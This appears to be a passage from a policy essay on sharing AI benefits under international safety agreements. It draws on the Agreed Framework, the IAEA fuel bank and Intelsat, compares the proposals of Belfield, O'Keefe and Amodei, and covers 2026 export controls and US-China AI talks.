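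Foreign customers who had broken no rule lost a service in one evening because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, even though Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model stays on American servers and only its capability crosses the border. An agency that bought hosted access from an American company would depend on the US government as well as on the company. Accascina, a former UN development official, objects that one national administration now decides which populations get such technology. In an action plan on 7 July, the European Commission acknowledged that advanced AI comes mainly from outside the European Union and that opaque processes often determine who can have it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

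The case is weaker evidence about how a government would treat a treaty. The United States had made no treaty promise to these users, and it might hesitate longer if cutting off ENISA meant breaking one. The suspension of Fable 5 also lasted less than three weeks, American customers lost access too, and everyone could still use older models. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, most countries would have wanted them to act quickly. A recipient has more reason to worry about how the government acted. It gave no detailed reasons, needed no approval from outside the Commerce Department and restored its own institutions' access first.

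### The reactors promised to North Korea

The United States and North Korea tried to make a bargain credible by dividing it into stages. In 1994, North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and was building two larger ones. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, it would freeze all three reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze, and stay in the NPT. The United States would arrange for North Korea to get two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to reduce trade barriers and move towards normal relations.

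North Korea had to freeze its plants almost at once, but it did not have to dismantle them until the new reactors were complete. The reactors' key nuclear parts would arrive only after North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its past plutonium production. Each side therefore held back its most valuable contribution until the other had acted.

North Korea froze the plants, and inspectors watched them for eight years. The oil came, but often late, because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The reactors fell far behind schedule. An international consortium, funded mostly by South Korea, poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in November the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The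 consortium suspended construction later that year and cancelled the project in 2006, with about a third of the work done and no reactor delivered. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

North Korea and the United States could each argue that the other had failed first to keep the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea had been acquiring enrichment technology while its plutonium plants were frozen. The United States was years late with the reactors it had promised and slow to lift sanctions. Opponents of the deal had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the Senate had not approved it as a treaty. A government that receives a promise from an American president has to consider whether the next president and the next Congress will support it.

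The stages limited what each side could lose. The consortium lost well over $1 billion but handed over no nuclear parts. North Korea lost the promised reactors but could restart its old one within months. This protected it against American bad faith, but it is also why its restraint ended so quickly. A freeze would offer less protection to a state with an AI programme, because the programme would be harder to restart. A government can lock up a data centre, but after eight years the chips would be obsolete and the engineers would be working elsewhere. The government might therefore insist on keeping a small research group, and inspectors would have to accept the risk that the group could grow again.

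### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank protects against a narrower danger, that suppliers might refuse to sell a country reactor fuel for political reasons. A government that fears this has a reasonable argument for building its own enrichment plant, which could also make bomb material. In 2006 the non-profit NTI, with Warren Buffett's backing, offered $50 million for an international reserve if governments added $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, but the agency finished stocking the bank only in 2019. The bank, at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan, can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years.

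A member state can ask the IAEA for fuel if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supplies to its power station and it cannot buy elsewhere. It must have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The agency must have found no diversion of that material in its latest safeguards report, and its board must not be considering any safeguards problem with the state. If the state meets these conditions, the director general can release the fuel without a political vote on the request. The state pays the market price in advance and may not enrich the fuel further or reprocess it without permission. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium itself.

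These conditions come close to what the earlier calculation requires. Only a state that keeps its safeguards obligations can get fuel, and it can do so even if the United States or Russia dislikes its government. Russia has offered a similar guarantee by keeping a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, and agreeing in advance to grant the export licences, although a customer would still have to trust Russia to honour them.

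No state is known to have drawn on the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The reserve may have discouraged suppliers from cutting off fuel for political reasons, or they may never have planned to. The reserve is also small, and it depends on the cooperation of Russia and China, with which the IAEA needed transit agreements because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

An AI agency could copy the conditions more easily than the uranium stockpile. Uranium keeps for decades, but hosted access can't be stored, and a model that is impressive today may be ordinary within a year. The nearest equivalent would be a sealed copy of the model in a computing centre that the agency controlled. The agency would run it for members only if the supplier withdrew, and could still keep the weights hidden from them and close a violator's account. But each extra copy gives thieves another target, so suppliers would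 probably entrust the agency only with older models.

### Making the supply more reliable

Donors could pay in advance. The health ministry in the earlier example was to receive about $33 million in instalments of roughly $8 million. If donors gave the whole sum to a trustee at the start, a new government in a donor country could not cancel it. The trustee would release each instalment only after inspectors reported that the recipient was following the rules, so the agency could still punish a violation. Giving the ministry the full sum directly would make the money even more secure, but the agency would have nothing left to withhold, so a trust is better for a safety agreement. However, a trust can protect only benefits that money can buy, and a foreign hospital could not have bought access to Fable 5 at any price on 13 June.

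Spreading computing centres across several countries would make it harder for one government to shut them all down. Suppose each of three centres has a 20% chance of closing during a ten-year agreement. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three close is less than 1%. If all three depend on licences from the same government, that chance could be close to 20%.

American policy in late 2026 suggests that the risks would not be independent. A new Commerce Department rule requires a licence for data centres abroad to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, even an operator outside the United States that had no part in importing it. The law firm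 doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November and lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries that now need licences for the advanced chips themselves. An agency centre in Singapore would therefore have needed Washington's permission to get new chips, and perhaps to serve Chinese members with the ones it had. Existing centres might keep running through a dispute, but they could not easily expand.

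Spreading the centres across countries would also make it harder for the agency to punish a state. If Kenya broke the rules and the agency told all its centres to close Kenya's account, a host country friendly to Kenya might refuse. The agency could require hosts to obey such orders, but then each host would want a say in when the agency gave them.

Using several model suppliers would make an agency more reliable only if the suppliers answered to different governments. Two American companies would not be enough, since Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A Chinese supplier would be less exposed to Washington, but US restrictions could still slow its work. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer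 Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing abroad.

If members had both an American and a Chinese supplier, a member that lost one could switch to the other. A member caught cheating could do the same unless both suppliers had agreed to cut it off together. Rival sponsors might be more interested in winning the customer. A country that keeps an open model ready on its own machines would also suffer less from a suspension, and equally so whether the suspension was unfair or deserved.

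Fixed release criteria, like those of the fuel bank, would protect honest members without helping those that cheat. They work best when inspectors can measure compliance. The IAEA can account for uranium by weight, but an inspector of AI development would have to judge whether a training run was too large or a laboratory had concealed one. Precise rules also take a long time to change. If someone found a way to make a hosted model design pathogens, the supplier would have to act even if the criteria didn't cover it.

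In such emergencies, the agreement could let the supplier suspend access at once, but the suspension would lapse unless an independent panel confirmed it within 14 days. Any exceptions to the suspension would have to be open to foreign and domestic users on the same terms. Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade the panel by 26 June, the day it restored access to the first American organisations. A panel could also review the punishment of a member accused of cheating. This would protect members who were wrongly accused, but those who had cheated would keep access for two more weeks unless the supplier could suspend them during the review.

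The panel could not force the United States to turn the servers back on. It could publish its finding, and it could award compensation if the suppliers had deposited money for that purpose when they signed. Compensation would mean little to a superpower that thought its security was at stake, but it might deter suspensions over tariffs or votes at the United Nations.

More testing before release would avoid some suspensions. An executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which American developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has since promised to expand early access for government testers. Foreign users might then get a model a month later but be less likely to lose it. However, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this path. The government could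 still stop a model after release, and recipients would have to plan for that.

### Whether conditions are coercive

Many governments would object to the conditions even if the supply were reliable. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that "sharing" may recreate dependency, and that competition between the United States and China pressures poorer countries as they choose allies and suppliers. They point to global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Those countries contributed first, as a state that restrained its AI industry would, and then had to rely on the other side's goodwill.

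Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries with enough bargaining power to demand better terms, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in April 2025. The size of India's market also makes a supplier's promise more believable, because American companies would lose a lot of money by cutting it off, whereas they would lose almost nothing by cutting off Malawi. The states that most need guarantees therefore have little power to enforce them unless they negotiate as a group.

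Whether a condition is coercive depends partly on what happens to a state that refuses it. If an agency offers Ghana computing time it never had, Ghana can decline and be no worse off. But if a leading state takes away something a country already had and offers to return it in exchange for a signature, the offer is much closer to a threat. Brazil became subject to the new chip licensing requirement in November 2026. If Washington later offered Brazil easy licences for joining a safety agreement, Brazilian officials could fairly call the offer coercive, even if the agreement was a good one.

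The content of the conditions also matters. A supplier can reasonably ask a government that receives powerful models to protect them from theft and admit inspectors, but demands that it vote with the United States or stop buying Chinese telephone equipment have nothing to do with the danger the models pose. An agreement could list the permitted conditions and forbid others, as the IAEA's Statute does, although a supplier could still apply pressure in private.

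The reply to the coercion charge is that unconditional sharing gives states no incentive to show restraint. Suppose the agency in the illustration gives the benefits worth 7 to every state, whether or not it joins. A state would then have 2 + 7 = 9 outside the agreement but still only 3 as a member, so it would stay out.

This reply justifies attaching conditions only to benefits that could persuade a state to accept restraint, such as large-scale computing, restricted models and the bigger grants. An agency would therefore lose little by promising never to cut off rural clinics' access to models.

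Dependence on foreign AI is harder to avoid, and refusing the agency's offer would not prevent it. The foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June had bought it on the open market, without a treaty, and had no agreed criteria or review panel to appeal to. For a country that cannot build its own frontier models, an agency with these protections would be less risky than a commercial contract. France or South Korea might instead spend the money on building its own model.

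## Who would distribute the benefits and on what terms

Fixed release criteria and a review panel would protect Kenya from an arbitrary cut-off only if the governments that control the chips and models agreed to respect them. Both Kenya and those governments will want to know who else belongs to the agency and how many votes each member has. Most of the detailed proposals, including the one that borrows most from the IAEA, put the United States and its allies at the centre.

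### An IAEA for AI, with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with a dual mandate. It would write safety standards for frontier models and check that developers followed them, and it would also help members with skills, computing infrastructure and projects for the public good. Members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure states to comply with the agency's safeguards by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not.

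Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of the AI safety institutes that several governments set up to test models. The institutes would first test models together and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at international summits. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised to publish, and would try inspecting data centres last. The IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to agree on its model for full inspections.

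The chip agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a hospital buying ordinary computers would not be affected. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. Belfield thinks the threat would remain effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since they go out of date within a few years. He also describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed electronic certificate. Exporters could then disable chips they had already shipped, but buyers would face the same risk of sudden suspension as users of a hosted model.

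The main reward is permission to buy advanced chips, which matters to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia because they import many of them. Belfield expects both states to resent the condition. The permission is worth nothing to Malawi, which could not afford a frontier data centre. The agency would have to offer Malawi something through its promotional work, and that would need funding. Belfield mentions a French commission's proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in developing countries.

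Belfield would like the governments of all the main frontier AI developers to join one agency, so that none could undercut the others on safety. But he doubts that China would join, given its rivalry with the United States, its objections to US chip controls and American fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. It would have the IAEA's functions but a narrower membership, since the IAEA included both Cold War superpowers from the start. It could not inspect laboratories in China, though it might bring the United Arab Emirates under common rules.

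### Coalitions that others could join

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes starting with an alliance whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting them. Sharing these benefits would partly compensate states for the burden of the rules. States that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among subsidised model access, help adapting models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

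O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when states decide what the benefits should be. Some developing countries feel that the IAEA's help fell short, and China may offer them technology with fewer conditions. But O'Keefe also worries that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. These concerns conflict because a recipient such as Kenya might well ask for chips in Nairobi, which it could keep after breaking the rules.

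States would negotiate common standards through an intergovernmental body and write them into their own laws. The body's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful members such as the United States would also use intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules could face expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks governments would not currently accept an international body that regulated their AI companies directly. He also admits the plan works best when private companies build the frontier models, because a government that polices companies honestly may still be lenient with its own military project.

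In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes starting with a coalition of democracies. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and reject its use for repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes every country eventually would.

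The condition on repression is difficult for a safety agreement because a one-party state could fail it while meeting every rule on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Keeping the condition would leave some dangerous projects outside the coalition's inspections, but dropping it would mean supplying chips to governments that might use them to watch their critics.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, proposes three steps. Companies would first admit independent evaluators. Democracies would then coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November, describes this last step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

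China would therefore get no advanced chips for cooperating. Its reward would be American restraint, as in arms control, and it would have to accept a lasting disadvantage in computing power. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its lead. That may be right if China worries more about accidents when it is behind. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the lagging state gives up the race because the leader shares technology with it, and export controls prevent that sharing.

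| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely first members | US allies, probably without China | The United States and democratic allies; most willing states could follow | Democracies; others could join by meeting the standards |
| What members get | Permission to buy advanced chips, and help using AI | A choice of model access, computing, training and cash | Chips, chipmaking equipment, defence and faster spread of AI's benefits |
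| Conditions | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | Domestic safety rules and limits on spreading dangerous capability | Safety rules, denial of chips to adversaries and no AI-powered repression |
| Voting | No rule proposed | No rule proposed, but some check on powerful members | No central vote; members keep full authority |
| Enforcement | No further chips | Inspection, peer review and expulsion | Exclusion from the shared supply chain |

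### How Intelsat divided votes

Without a voting rule, the countries with the chips would probably make most of the decisions. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, found a workable answer to the same problem. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites, but it offered other countries part-ownership of a single global system instead of just selling them telephone calls.

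Members paid for the satellites according to agreed shares and had votes in the same proportion. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61%. Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. On important questions, a proposal needed the largest member's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points. No one could overrule the United States, but it needed some European support to pass these proposals because Canada, Japan and Australia didn't have enough votes between them.

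A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. Votes depended on how much each member used the system, no member could cast more than 40% of them, and a separate assembly gave every government one vote. Comsat handed management over to an international staff during the 1970s. An AI agency could similarly let the United States start with a large share of the votes that shrank as other members used more computing time. The United States would probably accept this more readily than one vote per state, and the other members would know when their influence was due to grow.

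The United States had a reason to share communications satellites that is weaker for AI. An international telephone link needs a station at each end, so each new member made the system more valuable to the Americans. An AI model in California, by contrast, works just as well if nobody in Kenya uses it.

The American government shared the use of satellites much more readily than the ability to build and launch them. From 1965 its policy was to withhold help from countries that wanted commercial systems to compete with Intelsat. When France and Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, the United States insisted that they use the satellite only for experiments. The episode strengthened the European case for an independent launcher, and the Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. France could react the same way if an AI agency offered it hosted access on condition that France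 give up its own frontier models.

The Soviet Union objected to Intelsat's system of weighting votes by investment and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in which each state had one vote. Intersputnik's nine founders in 1971 were all communist countries, while Intelsat already had about 80 members. Alliances explain much of the difference in membership, but an equal vote in a smaller system was evidently not enough to attract many other states.

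Intelsat is weaker evidence about the conditions an agency could attach to benefits. It had no dangerous technology to inspect, and countries that didn't belong could buy its services. Its members accepted shared management of a profitable business, which is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a national laboratory.

### The argument that benefits are owed

All these designs assume that the leading states own what they would share and are entitled to set the terms. Some people reject that assumption and argue that those who contributed to AI models have a claim to part of the proceeds, whether or not their governments sign a treaty. Companies trained their models on writing, pictures and code from around the world, usually without paying for them, and some paid workers in Kenya low wages to label data.

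People everywhere also bear risks that they never agreed to. If someone used an American model to make a pathogen, the pathogen would not stay in the United States, and a hospital in Malawi would have fewer beds and ventilators than an American one. A safety agreement would give Malawi a further claim to the benefits, because it would close the frontier to latecomers soon after American and Chinese companies reached it. The benefits would then compensate Malawi for a lost opportunity, and nobody should have to earn such compensation through good behaviour.

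Supporters of the entitlement view can still oppose dangerous laboratories. They can say that every government has a duty not to endanger other people, and that this duty binds the United States as much as Malawi. But they object to making a patient's treatment depend on whether the patient's government fulfils that duty. If a minister hides an illegal training run and the agency cuts off the country's clinics, patients who had no idea the laboratory existed will lose their diagnoses.

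I find no easy answer to the point about patients, although the argument from contribution has more gaps.

It does not establish how much anyone is owed, and much of the training data came from rich countries. It also supports payments to people more clearly than payments to their governments.

States have tried to write a similar entitlement into law. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and required mining companies to share technology with an international authority and developing countries. Countries with the technology rejected these terms. The United States refused to join, and in 1994 other rich countries obtained an agreement that removed the compulsory technology transfer. Decades later, the authority had still distributed no mining revenue.

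In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation, Ryan (2026) applies the fairness argument to Amodei's June essay. He complains that the essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute. He wants a UN process on verification, and he wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the testing standards. He also wants a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

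Ryan also makes the practical argument that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, while a coalition can inspect mainly the places it already trusts. This is a serious problem for a coalition without China, but less serious in the case of the Gulf states, because their need for American chips gives a coalition some leverage over them. Ryan concedes that inspection is hard even in a broad body, since the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. They should, but a large country could still walk away.

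Developing states have been asking for money, through the proposed UN fund, and for a bigger say in shaping AI. They may welcome a benefit such as a cancer centre and still want to decide where it is built.

### Where fairness and incentives can agree

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, combines the two approaches. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework includes redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Someone who supports benefit sharing for reasons of fairness can therefore accept safety conditions on a powerful model without agreeing that every benefit is a reward for obedience.

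An agency could offer basic benefits to everyone and reserve others for members. In the earlier illustration, joining was worth 1 + 7 − 5 = 3 to a state, and staying out was worth 2. If the agency also gave every state basic help worth 3, such as clinic software and training, joining would be worth 6 and staying out would be worth 5. The state would still join, because the basic help adds the same amount to both options and leaves the incentive unchanged.

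The money for basic help has to be additional, though. If donors took it out of the original 7, members would receive only 4 in conditional benefits. Joining would still be worth 3, but staying out would be worth 5, so the state would stay out. Much of the practical conflict between fairness and incentives therefore depends on the size of the budget. Basic help might also change what the other benefits are worth. Electricity and trained engineers would make a shared computing centre more useful, while free access to a good model might make a state less interested in a slightly better one.

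| Case | If benefits are an incentive | If benefits are owed |
|---|---|---|
| A poor state refuses to sign | It can keep basic help, but gets no conditional benefits | It keeps its fair share |
| A member hides a training run | The agency withdraws computing time and large grants | The agency may withdraw dangerous tools, but patients and students keep their help |
| France and Malawi both join | France may get more, because it has more to restrain | Malawi should get more, because it needs more |
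| The agency has a model that could help make a pathogen | It restricts access | It restricts access on the same terms for rich and poor |
| Members vote on the rules | Large contributors may need extra votes to stay | States that bear the risks should have a real say |

No design can settle the case of France and Malawi for both sides as long as the money comes from one budget. Separate budgets would help, but someone would still have to decide how much goes into each.

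The entitlement view also needs another way to enforce the safety rules. If a state will receive its full share whatever it does, inspectors who find a violation can only threaten sanctions, trade restrictions or force. Those penalties might leave poor countries worse off than losing a grant would.

Both sides can agree that the agency should publish its reasons for refusing help, hear appeals and let recipients help write the terms. These protections strengthen the incentive to cooperate and meet part of the demand for respect, while placing very little burden on donors.

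### What exists at the end of 2026

No existing body does all this. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence, and the dialogue lets every government discuss it. Neither can inspect laboratories or has chips or model access to distribute. They share knowledge without asking for safety commitments, political support or purchases in return. The United States nevertheless voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026.

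China has sponsored its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai, and it was founded in July 2026. China's original proposal included joint innovation, help for developing countries and closer alignment of national rules and standards. It did not make help depend on inspections or limits on training, or openly require political loyalty or purchases, although an organisation based in Shanghai could easily favour Chinese suppliers and standards. The organisation is too new to have a record. It may remain mostly a place for meetings unless it receives a pledge of computing time or a large budget, which would make it a serious distributor.

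American programmes have more to offer and make more demands. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips. A small group of close allies would have faced almost no restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Countries under arms embargoes would have faced the tightest ones, with most of the world in between. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time.

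In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from government lenders. Buyers get access faster, and perhaps on better credit terms, but they have to buy American technology. These exports may do as much for development as some aid, though the programme does not require buyers to limit their own training of dangerous models.

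American deals in the Gulf come closer to conditional access. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, recommended that the United States keep developing data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking it in computing. It also recommended spreading useful applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. This is very close to the incentive an international agency would offer, but the stated purpose is to preserve an American lead.

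Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries that matter to the AI supply chain, such as Japan and South Korea. Members cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and try to reduce their dependence on rivals. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The two have no formal diplomatic relations, so each evidently valued a place in the supply chain enough to join a group with the other, but neither had to close a laboratory or admit inspectors.

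| Body or programme | Tied to rules on developing AI safely? | Tied to political alignment? | Tied to purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not in China's proposal | Not formally | Not formally |
| American AI export packages | No, though export controls apply | Partly | Yes |
| Gulf data-centre deals | Mainly rules against theft and diversion | Yes | Yes |
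| Pax Silica | No; its concern is secure supply | Yes | Partly, through investment and trade |

None of these programmes offers benefits in exchange for limits on a state's own development of AI. The American ones show that governments will attach conditions to chips and that buyers will accept some of them. So far those conditions mostly protect American technology and America's lead in AI.

### How rival sponsors can weaken safety rules

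Competition among sponsors is good for a country that wants cheap AI. Kenya, for example, could take a Chinese data centre, an American health programme and Emirati credit, and ask each sponsor to improve its offer.

Competition between sponsors can weaken the rules, because a sponsor can attract states by asking less of them as well as by giving them more. The state in the illustration gains 3 from joining the agency. Suppose a rival offers it a package with no inspections and a net value of 5. The agency can match this by raising its benefits from 7 to 9, or by relaxing its rules until their burden on the state falls from 5 to 3. Donors would have to pay for the extra benefits every year, whereas weakening an inspection clause would cost their finance ministries nothing. The rival can then relax its own remaining rules, and so on.

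Competition between sponsors would leave some conditions in place. Each sponsor would keep rules against theft and resale, because it wants to stop the recipient from passing its chips and models to the other sponsor. A limit on dangerous training protects every country, but a sponsor that insists on one would alone bear the loss if the recipient went to its rival. Competition will therefore tend to remove the rules that most benefit other countries.

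Nuclear suppliers dealt with this problem in the 1970s by agreeing on common conditions of sale. In 1978, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did something similar for export loans by agreeing on minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. They still competed for customers, but could no longer do so by offering ever cheaper credit.

AI sponsors could also agree on minimum conditions. The United States and China might both refuse large quantities of chips to any country that did not report big training runs, while still competing on price, quality and service. They could do this without sharing an agency or approving of each other's customers. But each would have to believe that the other was refusing too, and a secret sale of computing time is harder to detect than a reactor. China also stayed outside the export-credit agreement, which is a discouraging precedent.

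### Whether Washington and Beijing want a common arrangement

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI more seriously in the second half of 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Trump administration calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI.

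Trump did not want the talks to go much further. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke more about risk and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be a result of the leaders' next meeting.

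Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help any later agreement, since two sponsors can hardly demand the same safety tests from their customers if they disagree about what a test should measure.

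Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA adds that Washington has licensed some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processors. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include an agency with power over American companies.

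China's position is less clear. It has created an international organisation and talks readily about shared responsibility, but it has not offered to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. It also distrusts American plans. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to "exclude China" from global AI governance. This distrust is understandable because the proposal would keep the chip controls.

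The US and Chinese governments both want to hear about accidents and avoid misunderstandings, but neither has announced a plan to share AI with other countries through a jointly run body. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that other countries could have less influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race. A narrow deal between Washington and Beijing could have the same effect, because the incident channel connects only the two of them. If a Chinese model disabled hospitals in Brazil, Brazil would have no right to a warning. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Brazil and India, as members, could at least ask to receive warnings too.
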